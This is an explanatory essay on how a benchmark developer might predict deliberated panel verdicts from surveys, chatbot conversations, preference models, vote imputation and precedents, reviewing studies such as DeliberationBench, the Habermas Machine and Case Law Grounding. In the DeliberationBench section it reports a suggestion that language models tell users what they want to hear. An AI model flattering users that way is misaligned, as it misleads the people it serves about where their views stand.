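### The same questions on both sides of the test

The researchers drew the test set at random from the whole dataset, so the same people and questions could appear in both training and test data. This is the leaky split described in the previous section.

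For each slow answer in the test set, the researchers removed the same person's medium answer to that question from the training data, and removed the fast answer with 80% probability. So most of the time the algorithms could not look up a person's quick guess and adjust it. But the researchers left other people's answers in the training data, and the pooled regression uses only those. For a question with no answers, it can predict a general average at best. The 29% improvement therefore shows that a few people's answers help predict another person's answer to the same question, but it is almost no evidence about questions that nobody has seen.

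The version with 97% of the slow answers hidden is closer to the developer's situation, a benchmark with first opinions on every case and verdicts on a few. Questions averaged fewer than three slow answers before any were hidden, so most probably had none left, and the algorithms had to estimate slow answers mainly from fast ones. However, the published errors combine questions that kept a slow answer with questions that kept none. A cleaner test would have hidden every slow answer on, say, a fifth of the questions.

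### What has changed since 2018

The language models' weak results reflect the models available at the time. Evans and colleagues tried several and found it difficult to train or fine-tune them on so small a dataset without overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training examples instead of general patterns. Three years later, *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) found that fine-tuned models missed the answers to Fermi problems by two orders of magnitude on average, only slightly better than predicting the same number every time. Current models have far more general knowledge and do not need to learn English from the dataset's 2,379 questions.

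Nobody seems to have rerun the 2018 experiment with such a model, although the team published its data and code in the repository *Predicting Slow Judgments*. A rerun on the Politifact half would need care, because PolitiFact's rulings are online and a current model may have memorized them. The Fermi questions are safer because the researchers wrote them. Recent work on Fermi problems mostly tests whether models get the number right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), for example, has small models give an estimate, read their peers' answers and revise over two more rounds. That set-up isn't designed to predict what people would say after thinking longer.

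*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) is closer to the Politifact task. It trains standard algorithms to predict the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, at PolitiFact and at the Australian service RMIT ABC Fact Check, from crowd workers' judgments of the same statements. The crowd workers rated each statement on several dimensions, and the algorithms also received data on how the workers behaved, including their web searches. This additional information helped predict the experts' verdicts. As Evans and colleagues remark, a fact-checker's ruling is an especially slow judgment, so this is a case of predicting slow verdicts from quicker ones. It suggests that the developer should record more than a yes or no from survey respondents, such as their reasons, their confidence and what they looked up.

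The 2018 tasks concerned facts, and extra time mostly made people more confident in their answers. On other kinds of question, extra time may push answers in a consistent direction. In earlier research that *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) builds on, people judging whether somebody had broken a rule favored the literal wording more when an experimenter made them wait before answering. The proposed explanation is that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. If so, giving them even more time should make no difference. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews research suggesting that immediate judgments rely on readily available cues such as fluency and coherence, while later ones can take outcomes into account. People who rate an AI system's answers straight away may therefore overrate fluent, coherent ones.

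A consistent gap like this would help the developer. If quick judgments of 200 cases were too lenient towards fluent answers by about the same amount each time, a predictor could learn the correction from those 200 and apply it to the other 2,000. Gaps that depend on the particular arguments raised in discussion are much harder to learn.

### Estimating what a well-informed public would think

Political scientists came to this problem by asking how far a poorly informed electorate's opinions differ from the ones it would hold if it knew more. They used large surveys that included factual questions about politics, and estimated from the well-informed respondents what similar but less informed people would think if they knew more.

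Suppose 1,000 people say whether an AI assistant should find a former tenant's address for a landlord. Half own their homes and half rent. A short quiz on privacy and tenancy law divides them into well-informed and poorly informed groups.

| | Well informed | Poorly informed | Support in the survey | Support if all were well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants (500) | 100 people, 20% in favour | 400 people, 50% in favour | 220 people | 100 people |
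| Owners (500) | 300 people, 60% in favour | 200 people, 70% in favour | 320 people | 300 people |
| Everyone (1,000) | 400 people, 50% in favour | 600 people, 57% in favour | 54% | 40% |

In the survey, 54% are in favour. The method assumes that the 400 poorly informed tenants would, if they knew more, split the same way as the 100 well-informed tenants, and likewise for owners. Informed support then comes to 40%, so the predicted verdict is no. Counting only the well-informed respondents would give 50%, which is wrong because three quarters of them are owners, while owners are only half the population.

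With more than a couple of background characteristics, the cells of such a table become too small, so researchers fit an equation. For this example it would be

P(in favour) = *F*(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × owner + *b*₂ × informed + *b*₃ × owner × informed),

where "owner" and "informed" are 1 or 0, and *F*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The values *b*₀ = 0, *b*₁ = 0.85, *b*₂ = −1.39 and *b*₃ = 0.94 reproduce the four percentages in the table. The last term lets information affect owners differently from tenants. To get the informed estimate, the researcher keeps everyone's background as it is, sets "informed" to 1 for everyone, and averages the resulting probabilities. Real applications include many more characteristics, such as age, income, education, region and religion.

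Larry Bartels applied the method to American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). His results contradicted both the idea that poorly informed voters use shortcuts to vote as if they were fully informed and the idea that their individual mistakes cancel out in a large electorate. Scott Althaus studied policy questions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, using the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. He found that differences in knowledge between groups, along with the public's modest average knowledge, can significantly distort measures of collective opinion. The public may look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everybody were equally well informed.

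The method is attractive for a benchmark because it needs no deliberation. A survey with a quiz would produce an estimate for all 2,200 cases, and the developer could keep all 200 real verdicts for testing.

The method's weak point is that it assumes informed and uninformed people with the same background differ only in what they know. Tenants who have read up on privacy law may have done so because they were already worried about being traced. In that case the 20% describes worried tenants, and 400 other tenants might learn the same facts and still split evenly. Adding more background characteristics helps only if a survey can measure whatever makes people seek out information, and temperament and values are hard to measure. A deliberative poll avoids this problem by informing people who had not chosen to inform themselves.

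The estimate for all the tenants also rests on the answers of 100 people. From sampling error alone, the 95% interval is about 12% to 28% for their 20%, and roughly 35% to 45% for the overall figure of 40%. In a closer case, the interval would include both verdicts. Somebody also has to write a quiz that suits each case. General political knowledge may be enough for presidential elections, but a benchmark about AI assistants needs questions about privacy, medicine or whatever else each case involves. Deciding which facts people must know to count as informed raises the same difficulties as writing a balanced briefing.

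### Regression against a real deliberative poll

*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) tested the regression method by comparing its estimates with the results of a deliberative poll on the same respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar results. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' preferences across a range of prominent policy areas. Much of that effect cancelled out between people, so average opinion usually moved only modestly, but it shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

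Sturgis takes the similarity as some support for both approaches, which is reasonable because they have different flaws. The regression can credit information with effects that come from the character of the people who seek it out. The poll's results can reflect the moderators, the briefing or the persuasiveness of particular participants. There is no obvious reason why these different flaws would produce similar results.

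Broad similarity to the poll is a weaker reason to use the regression for writing labels. If most shifts are modest, a forecast of no shift will also look broadly similar to the poll, and it takes no work. The developer needs to know whether the regression identified the minority of issues on which opinion moved a lot and got the direction right.

Luskin and colleagues reject the claim that individual errors offset each other, so that public opinion as a whole is essentially what it would be if everyone were well informed. They present the deliberative poll as a way to narrow the gap between actual and well-informed opinion, the same gap that the regressions estimate. But a deliberative poll adds discussion to information. If hearing from people in different circumstances changes minds in ways that learning facts does not, a regression on quiz scores will miss that part of the shift.

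Fishkin and Luskin found that social background hardly predicts who changes their mind in a deliberative poll. This doesn't quite rule out the regression, which only has to get the group's average right. But it suggests that interactions between knowledge and background, which matter a lot in the landlord example, may be weaker in practice than in that example's invented table.

### Ten minutes with a language model

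The DeliberationBench study used a newer kind of quick signal, a private conversation with a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues wanted to judge whether language models influence people's views in a good way, using deliberative polls as the standard. One can also read their data as a test of whether short conversations predict how deliberation changes opinion.

They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each one to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The topics covered the 65 proposals mentioned earlier. Half came from Meta's 2023 Community Forum, a deliberative poll about how chatbots should behave, and the rest came from three America in One Room polls, including the Dallas one. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the model, and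 rated them again.

Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with a model. The instructions encouraged them to treat it as a discussion partner for exploring their own views, and the researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. These conversations averaged ten minutes and 6.6 participant messages. The other quarter, a control group, talked to the chatbot about travel. Because many of the proposals concerned chatbots, this group was needed to check whether just using one changed people's views about them.

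Individual ratings changed by 0.94 points on average on the America in One Room proposals and by 1.30 on the Meta ones, and about 44% of participants said that the conversation had changed their views. Across proposals, the average change after the conversations was positively associated with the average change in the original poll (p = 0.02 for the America in One Room proposals and 0.01 for the Meta ones). The researchers found no evidence of an association in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26). The association after the conversations also held within groups defined by party and by initial attitude, so it wasn't just due to one party's supporters changing their ratings.

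The control result is slightly uncertain because that group had only about 1,000 people, against about 3,000 who discussed their topic, so its average changes were noisier and an association was harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two associations differ would be more convincing than finding one significant and the other not. Still, conversations about holidays seem unlikely to change opinions in the way a deliberative poll does, and the simplest explanation is that discussing the topic produced the association.

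Across the 12 topics, the researchers found no significant overall difference between the six models in how they moved opinions, even though participants rated some as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others. A developer who wanted to use such conversations as a signal could probably pick any of the six.

The conversations did not bring people's ratings closer together, however. In the original polls, the spread of ratings (their standard deviation) fell by 0.13. After the conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the America in One Room proposals and by 0.10 on the Meta ones. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so part of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but stayed about the same after the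 conversations (+0.03).

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than people with opposing views do, though their data don't confirm it. Whatever the cause, the result makes these conversations a poor guide to whether a group could reach a consensus, because a consensus depends on people who disagree moving towards each other. The conversations might still help predict an average verdict.

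### From an average shift to a single verdict

A p-value of 0.02 means that an association this strong would rarely arise if the two sets of shifts were unrelated. It does not measure how accurate a prediction for one proposal would be, which depends on how closely the two sets of shifts follow each other. A correlation measures that closeness on a scale from −1 to 1.

If every proposal counted as independent evidence, p-values of 0.02 on about 30 proposals and 0.01 on about 35 would both correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.43. But proposals on the same topic are not independent, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that noise in both the polls and the experiment makes the measured association weaker than the true one. So 0.43 is only a working value for judging how useful an association of this strength would be.

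When the correlation is *r*, the typical error of the best straight-line forecast is √(1 − *r*²) times the error of always forecasting the average shift. For *r* = 0.43 that factor is 0.90, so forecasting from the conversations would remove about a tenth of the error. If shifts in both settings follow bell curves centred on zero, the conversation and the poll would move opinion in the same direction on about 64% of proposals, compared with 50% by chance.

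To predict a verdict, the developer would add the predicted shift to the support found in the first survey. If shifts in deliberative polls average zero with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a forecast from the conversations would have an error of about 10.8 points, and a typical predicted shift would be about 5 points. The table gives the probability that a majority is still in favour after deliberation, for three levels of initial support, when the predicted shift is a 5-point fall.

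| Support in the first survey | Majority still in favour, judging by the survey alone | Majority still in favour, after conversations that point to a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 63% | 46% |
| 60% | 80% | 68% |
| 70% | 95% | 92% |

On the case with 54% support, the conversations change the predicted verdict from yes to no, but the predicted probability of yes is still 46%, so the new label is barely better than a coin toss. On the case with 70% support, they change almost nothing. At this strength of association, the initial level of support matters far more than the shift predicted from the conversations, and the first-majority baseline would be hard to beat. The conversations would be more useful for identifying doubtful cases, because a developer who knows that a 54% majority is as likely as not to disappear can send that case to a real group.

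The arithmetic also treats support as a single percentage, but the study's association concerns average ratings. The two can lead to opposite verdicts, as the landlord's case showed. A predictor trained on shifts in average ratings would have to learn separately how to infer majorities from averages, and that inference is less reliable after the conversations because opinions are more spread out.

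Leakage is a risk here too, since the polls took place between 2019 and 2023, before developers released the six models. It is fine for a model to have learned the arguments that participants found persuasive, since a good briefing also contains them. But a model trained on reports of how opinion moved in Dallas might steer a conversation in the same direction, and no such report would exist for a new benchmark case.

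Of the 4,088 people who had conversations, about 3,070 discussed the 65 proposals. Covering 2,000 new cases with as many people per case would take about 94,000 conversations, or nearly 16,000 hours of participants' time. That is far less time than real deliberation would need, but far more than a survey would. Since the conversations add so little on cases with a clear first majority, it would make sense to run them only on the close ones. If a quarter of the 2,000 cases were close, about 24,000 conversations would be enough.

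## Can a model trained on a few deliberated verdicts label new items?

The algorithms that Evans and colleagues tested in 2018 learned almost nothing from the wording of a question, so they could not predict answers to one that nobody had answered. A current language model can use the text of the landlord's request, along with what it learned in training about tenancy, privacy and stalking. The developer wants to use the 200 deliberated cases to turn that general knowledge into predictions of what a panel would decide. The three main methods for doing this each make a different assumption about how verdicts relate to quicker judgments.

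### Three recipes and what they assume

A developer can collect cheap survey answers on the whole benchmark, or on a much larger pool of similar cases, and train a model to predict the answers from each item's wording. The developer then adjusts the model on the 150 training verdicts so that it predicts panels' verdicts instead of survey answers.

The adjustment has to be small, because a large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) and 150 examples cannot determine them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) deals with a similar shortage, that of a new user who will answer only a few questions about their preferences. The method learns a set of features from many people's judgments, freezes them, and then estimates just a few coefficients for the new user. A developer could treat the panel as the new user:

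P(panel says yes to case *x*) = *F*(*w*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*φ*ₖ(*x*)).

Here the features *φ* come from the cheap labels, *F* is the same function as in the earlier regression, and only the coefficients *w* are fitted to the verdicts. With ten features, there are 15 verdicts per coefficient.

This assumes that panels and survey respondents notice the same things about a case and differ only in how they weigh them. Suppose panels turn against the landlord because somebody points out that a violent ex-partner could tell the same story. If hardly any survey respondents thought of that, none of the ten features will represent it, so no choice of coefficients can account for it.

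The developer can also take the level of support from the survey and train a model to predict only the opinion shift. Suppose 40 of the 200 deliberated cases involve the privacy of somebody outside the conversation, and support for helping fell by 9 points on average in those cases. If shifts have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of that average is 12/√40, or about 1.9 points, so the true average fall is probably between 5 and 13 points. A new privacy case with 55% support in the survey is then forecast at 46%, which changes its label from yes to no. But because shifts vary so much between cases, the probability that a panel would say no is only about 63%.

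If nothing about a case helps predict its shift, this correction recipe does little harm, because cross-validation will tend to favour shrinking the predicted shifts towards zero, which leaves the first-majority baseline. But the developer needs a first opinion on every case, from the same sort of people who sit on the panels. The recipe also assumes that shifts follow a pattern that shows in the wording or the survey answers, and 200 cases can reveal only a strong and simple pattern.

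The third recipe needs no training. The developer puts some deliberated cases and their verdicts into a language model's prompt, adds a new case and asks for the verdict. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) adds a step. One language model reads a person's example ratings and writes a description of that person's values, and a second model uses the description to predict the person's ratings of unseen items. A similar profile of a panel might read "puts the safety of absent people above the user's convenience". An advantage is that the panel's members could read the profile and object to it.

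The prompt recipe assumes that the model can apply a few examples to cases that look quite different, and that the examples override its own leanings. There is some reason to doubt the second assumption. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's model Claude to vote on comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its votes were significantly closer to those of the more progressive of the town's two opinion groups. They gave it no examples to imitate, but when none of a model's examples are relevant to a case, it will probably fall back on the same leanings. Its errors on 2,000 cases would then tend to go in one direction instead of cancelling out.

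### Eye disease, where a small set of discussed labels helped

The clearest success with a few discussed labels comes from medicine. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues trained a neural network to grade diabetic damage in retinal photographs on a five-step scale, from none to the most advanced form. They used three sets of images.

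| Set | Images | Where the grades came from | What the researchers used them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,665,151 | Ordinary grading by a screening programme's graders and by ophthalmologists | Fitting the network's weights |
| Tuning | 3,737 | Three retina specialists graded separately, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed | Choosing settings, such as image resolution and network design |
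| Test | 1,958 | The same procedure, with different patients | Measuring the result |

The discussed grades in the tuning set cover about 0.22% of the images. The researchers used them only to choose between versions of the model, not to train its weights, so this is a variant of the cheap-labels recipe.

The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), reports that the small tuning set and higher-resolution images helped raise the AUC for at least moderate disease from 0.934 to 0.986. This means the number of pairs the network put in the wrong order fell from about 66 in every 1,000 to 14.

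It is unclear how much of this came from the labels alone. The preprint gives a slightly different starting AUC, 0.942, and splits the improvement into two steps. Raising the resolution from 299 to 779 pixels a side brought the AUC to 0.960. The other changes, including more training images, a newer network design and training on all five grades instead of a yes or no, brought it to 0.986. Krause and colleagues did not report results for the same network tuned on undiscussed grades, which would show how much the labels contributed. They list training directly on discussed grades as future work.

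The discussed grades helped indirectly, by making improvements easier to see. For detecting at least mild disease, higher resolution seemed to add only about one percentage point of AUC when the researchers scored the network against the specialists' majority vote. Against the consensus grades, it raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. A team with only majority votes might have decided that the larger images weren't worth using. This suggests that the developer could at least use some of the 200 verdicts to pick the best of several predictors trained on other data.

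For at least moderate disease, the final network scored 0.986 against both the majority vote and the consensus, which gives no sign that it had learned anything specific to discussion. The detailed results on the 1,813 gradable test images support this more strongly.

| Compared with the consensus grade | Exact grade matched | At least moderate disease detected | Other images correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
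| The specialists' majority before discussion | 94% | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 89% | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| The network | 86% | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The specialists' majority is the first-majority baseline, and it matched the exact grade more often than the network did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because the three specialists who voted were the same three who later reached the consensus. The researchers had also set the network to flag possible disease readily, because in screening a missed case is worse than a false alarm. A different threshold would have cleared more healthy eyes. Still, a high AUC does not mean the labels are more accurate than a vote by the experts.

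Discussion also changed little here. It reversed the specialists' majority on whether disease was at least moderate for 35 of the 1,813 images (2%), compared with 3 of 22 proposals in the Dallas summary. In 25 of those 35 images, the majority had missed the disease. The labels made without discussion were therefore already close to the verdicts, which is when the recipe that relies on such labels should work best.

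The reasons for the remaining disagreements also make them easier to learn. A retina specialist reviewed 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), and in 20% the disagreement was over whether a mark was an artifact. Once a colleague points to the spot, the others can see it too. Dust on a lens leaves the same mark on many photographs, so a network can learn to ignore it. Some disagreements concerned the definitions of the grades, but the specialists settled many of those by making the definitions of an established scale more precise.

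The nine people who discussed the landlord's request had no scale to refine, and they could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. The question is also the same for all 1.67 million retinal images, but different for each of the developer's 2,200 cases. A pretrained language model makes up for part of that difference because its training text included many related questions, but the eye-disease result doesn't show how much.

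### Predicting what each member of a group will endorse

Models that predict people's views on new statements come closer to the developer's subject. A well-known one is part of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps groups find common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second, the preference model, predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the winners. The members rank those statements themselves and write critiques of the top one, and the system then repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

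*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker et al., 2022) describes an earlier DeepMind system that used a similar preference model. The model takes the question, one person's written opinion and a draft statement, and predicts a score for how much that person would like the statement. The researchers trained it on 10,434 pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently, after discarding the ratings of about a third of the participants, whose answers varied too much when they saw the same statement twice.

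Their test follows the rule about holding out whole items. They split the data by question. They also grouped all 2,922 questions into 125 topics and held out 302 questions from 14 of the topics. On test questions, the model picked the statement that a person preferred more often than six simple rules did, including "choose the longer statement" and "choose the one that shares most words with the person's opinion". In a more practical test on the unseen topics, people agreed more with statements that the preference model had selected than with unselected statements from the same drafting model.

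Two of their findings are less encouraging for a developer with few verdicts. The researchers adjusted only the last 25 layers of a 70-billion-parameter language model, and it still began to overfit before finishing one pass through the 10,434 pairs. Many pairs were near-duplicates, which partly explains the overfitting, but the developer has only 150 examples. When the researchers collected 57% more pairs, using better drafts, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

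The model in the 2022 study was also not trained on deliberated verdicts, because participants wrote their own opinion and then rated the drafts without any discussion. It learned to predict first opinions about new statements. The Habermas Machine's model predicts rankings of both the initial and the revised statements. Its target is partly deliberated, since people rank the revised statements after reading a group statement and criticising it. But the model does not predict their final position on the question itself, which Tessler and colleagues measured separately in surveys before and after deliberation.

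One of their experiments shows why first opinions may not be enough. In it, 245 people went through the usual procedure, but half of the revised statements they ranked came from a version of the system that was not given their critiques. The groups ranked these statements lower than the ones that took the critiques into account, so the critiques contained information about what people would endorse that their initial paragraphs did not. A benchmark predictor has no critiques to work from, because nobody has discussed the case.

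The preference model also needs a written opinion from each person on each question. For each of the 2,000 remaining cases, people would have to write several paragraphs, at five minutes per paragraph. Bakker and colleagues found that participants were more likely to reject a statement when the system had silently left out their opinions, so the developer can't save money by writing a single typical opinion for each case.

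### Filling in votes that people did not cast

Online consultations raise a similar problem on a much larger scale. On Polis, people write short comments and vote on one another's, and on Remesh they respond to one another's answers. Nobody can read everything. The largest consultation studied in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) had 54,421 participants and 4,366 propositions, and the votes covered less than 0.4% of the possible participant-proposition pairs. Platforms therefore predict the missing votes.

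Lequeu and colleagues describe and retest a slightly simplified version of a method that Konya and colleagues published in 2022. The method learns a list of numbers for each participant from their votes. A language model turns the text of each proposition into numbers, and the method learns to convert these into a list on the same scales as the participants' lists. It then multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and converts the total into the probability that the participant agrees. If a participant has the numbers (1.2, −0.5) and a proposition has (0.8, 0.4), the total is 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76, which corresponds to a 68% chance of agreement.

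The method gets a proposition's numbers from its text, so it can make predictions about propositions that nobody has voted on, which is what the developer needs. A panel could take the place of a participant who has voted on 200 propositions. But the retest doesn't show how well this works for new propositions, because Lequeu and colleagues assigned votes to training and test data at random. This is the leaky split described earlier, though it is reasonable for a platform that wants to fill gaps in existing votes.

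Their main finding is that a method can predict individual votes well without predicting a group's position well. They compared several kinds of method on 14 consultations from the platforms Polis, Remesh and Make. For each proposition, they calculated a 95% interval for the approval rate from the votes people had cast, then checked whether the rate still fell inside it after the model had filled in the missing votes. No method kept the rate inside the interval for 95% of the propositions in any consultation. The method that predicted individual votes most accurately ranked fifth on this measure, and accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in it across methods and consultations. The method of Konya and colleagues offered the best compromise between the two.

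The way these models fill in votes probably explains part of the problem. If each of 1,000 people has a 60% chance of supporting a proposition, a model with the correct probabilities that records each person's more likely vote will predict 100% approval, when the true figure is about 60%. It will still get about 60% of the individual votes right, which is the best any model could do. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the correct approval rate of 60%. A developer who predicts verdicts from individual votes should therefore average probabilities and check the average against real verdicts.

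Lequeu and colleagues also measured, for each proposition, the largest error in any group's approval rate, with groups defined by characteristics such as age or politics. This error averaged 21.7 percentage points for the best method, which they consider too high for democratic use. I read that number cautiously because it partly reflects small samples. One of the three consultations with data on these characteristics had 7,547 votes on 1,296 propositions, or about six votes each, and the test used only 15% of the votes. With so few votes, even a perfect model would show large errors for some group.

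Predictions of individual votes improved as the number of known votes per participant rose from one to 16 and beyond, but the predicted approval rates did not become more plausible. This suggests that asking each survey respondent about more cases might not fix a developer's biased group-level prediction.

Small and colleagues tried the prompt recipe on the Bowling Green consultation, in which about 2,000 residents voted on how to improve the town. They gave a language model a participant's earlier votes and asked whether that person would agree with another comment. The model had no special training for the task. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, and it was at least 90% confident in most cases.

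They report calibration, not accuracy, but the calibration figures imply a minimum accuracy. If a little over half of the predictions are right at least 90% of the time, and the rest at least 50% of the time, the model is right on at least 70% overall. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many comments in such a consultation are easy to predict. Nearly everybody wants less traffic, for example. They don't compare the model with a baseline that gives each comment its overall approval rate, which would be the useful comparison. The votes had also been online for some time, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

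In all of this work on platforms, the predicted votes are closer to first opinions than to deliberated verdicts. People vote while reading other participants' comments, without balanced briefing or organised discussion, and nobody records their views before and after. Small and colleagues also reject using vote prediction to replace participants. They would use it only to fill in missing votes for people who took part, and they warn that it may misrepresent people with an unusual mix of opinions.

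### Whether anyone has tried the whole procedure

As of autumn 2026, there seems to be no published study of the developer's whole procedure, though one could exist under another name in a field like medical grading. The closest studies each leave out part of it.

| Study | What the model predicts | When people gave that judgment | What the test held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | Specialists' consensus grade | After discussion | New patients, but the same question every time |
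| Bakker and colleagues | Which draft statement a person prefers | Before any discussion | Whole questions, some on unseen topics |
| Tessler and colleagues | How each member ranks draft group statements | Before and during mediated discussion | Topics absent from training |
| Lequeu and colleagues | Missing votes on propositions | While reading others' propositions | Randomly chosen votes |
| Small and colleagues | A participant's vote on another comment | While reading others' comments | A single vote at a time |

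Only the eye-disease study has real consensus verdicts as its target, and only the DeepMind studies hold out whole questions about values. A study could combine the two using existing methods. It would mostly need verdicts on a few hundred varied questions, with the participants' first opinions on each.

Tessler and colleagues collected data in roughly this form. In their three main experiments, 349 groups discussed three questions each, for a total of 1,047 rounds, with every member's position recorded before and after discussion. Members disagreed at the start in about 77% of the rounds. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds, depending on the experiment, and the initial minority in 20–26%. Someone could train a model on some of these questions to predict the final positions on others, and compare it with the first-majority baseline.

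Groups of five are too small to give consistent verdicts, however. If 60% of the population would support a proposal after discussion, a random group of five has a majority in favour only 68% of the time, and two such groups agree 57% of the time. Almost any predictor would score poorly against verdicts that inconsistent. The same researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which a representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed nine questions in small groups. Support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, so the majority view changed on at least two of the nine questions.

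The assembly's verdicts are much steadier, but nine items are too few to tell whether a predictor beats the baseline. A researcher could train on the 1,047 rounds, leaving out those on the assembly's topics, and use the assembly as a first rough test. A fair trial would need perhaps 200 questions with at least 100 participants on each. At three questions per person, that comes to about 6,700 people, more than the 5,734 who took part in all the Habermas Machine experiments.

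## Can rulings and guidelines from past deliberations settle new cases?

A group that has discussed the landlord's request can explain its verdict, and its reasons might settle other cases too. The fitted predictors of the previous section mostly learn from the verdict alone. Law has two older ways to carry decisions over to new disputes. In common-law systems, judges follow earlier rulings on similar cases, called precedents. In systems based on codes, legislators write general rules that judges apply. The developer could likewise match each of the 2,000 new cases to similar ones among the 200 deliberated cases, or have the panels write rules that other people or a language model then apply.

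### Matching a new case to decided ones

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned the use of precedents into a procedure with three steps.

1. Find similar cases. Software converts the text of every case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then retrieves the 15 decided cases closest to the new one.
2. Select the precedents. A judge marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applying. A past case doesn't apply if some critical aspect differs. For example, an argument in a case about an adult may not carry over to a minor.
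3. Reach a judgment. The most common decision among the selected precedents becomes the verdict. If there is a tie, the decision of the closest precedent wins. If the judge rejects all 15, the closest retrieved case still decides.

In the human version, the judge is a member of the community or group whose standards are at stake. In the other version, an older OpenAI model (gpt-4-turbo-preview) receives the new case with one past case at a time and outputs "relevant" or "not relevant".

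Chen and Zhang tried both versions on two tasks. In one, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments in three of the site's communities. In the other, 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale. One group of these raters had only seen toxic posts, and the other had also been the target of them. For comparison, other participants and the same model worked from written rules instead of past cases. The precedents were a random 10% of each dataset, close to the developer's 9%, and the test cases were new items from another 10%.

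| Group | Advantage of precedents over rules, human judges | Advantage of precedents over rules, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen toxic posts | +16.7 points | +23.6 points |
| Toxicity, raters who had also been targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

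These are large gains in accuracy, but the samples were small. In the human result for r/Coronavirus, about three people judged a single batch of ten comments under each method, so the 23.3-point gain probably means seven more correct answers out of 30. The design of the toxicity comparison also favoured precedents, because both groups of raters got the same list of rules, whereas each group's precedents carried its own past ratings. Part of the gain may come from learning how strict each group is.

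The participants who used precedents also gave their own verdict after reviewing the 15 cases, which they were free to ignore. In four of the five groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people working from rules, and the gain appeared only when the selected precedents determined the answer. People were apparently better at recognising similar cases than at predicting what their group would decide. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those of people working from rules.

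Chen and Zhang also simulated retrieving fewer cases. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one group and five for another, but for r/Games it was still improving at ten. It was also erratic when the system retrieved only one or three cases. The developer couldn't tell in advance how many cases would be enough.

The Reddit precedents were moderators' actual decisions on each comment, and the toxicity precedents were averages of ratings that individuals had given separately, so neither set consisted of deliberated verdicts. The study is therefore evidence that precedents can extend a group's ordinary judgments to new cases, which is one step of the developer's problem. To save effort, Chen and Zhang asked judges only whether a past case applied, not why.

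### Rules that come out of a discussion

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had earlier tried to turn discussions into written rules. They observed that people's ratings of an item can vary because the item is ambiguous, in which case more context should help, or because people understand it and still disagree, in which case discussion should help.

To separate ambiguity from disagreement, each annotator gave a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. Wide ranges indicate ambiguity. The disagreement measure compares how much two annotators' ranges overlap with how much they would overlap by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose Ana accepts 0.2 to 0.4 and Ben accepts 0.3 to 0.7. Half of Ana's range lies inside Ben's. A range as wide as Ben's would cover 40% of hers by chance, so her agreement with him is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If Ben had accepted 0.5 to 0.9 instead, her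 agreement with him would be 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The disagreement score for an item combines these values across all the annotators and reverses the sign.

The study used 50 pairs of words, which annotators rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they rated for toxicity. Forty other crowd workers discussed the items in online chats of two or three people. They could see one another's ranges, and nobody could leave until somebody had proposed a guideline to prevent similar disagreements. The researchers removed duplicates, added the remaining six guidelines for word similarity and five for toxicity to the instructions, and gave the items to new annotators.

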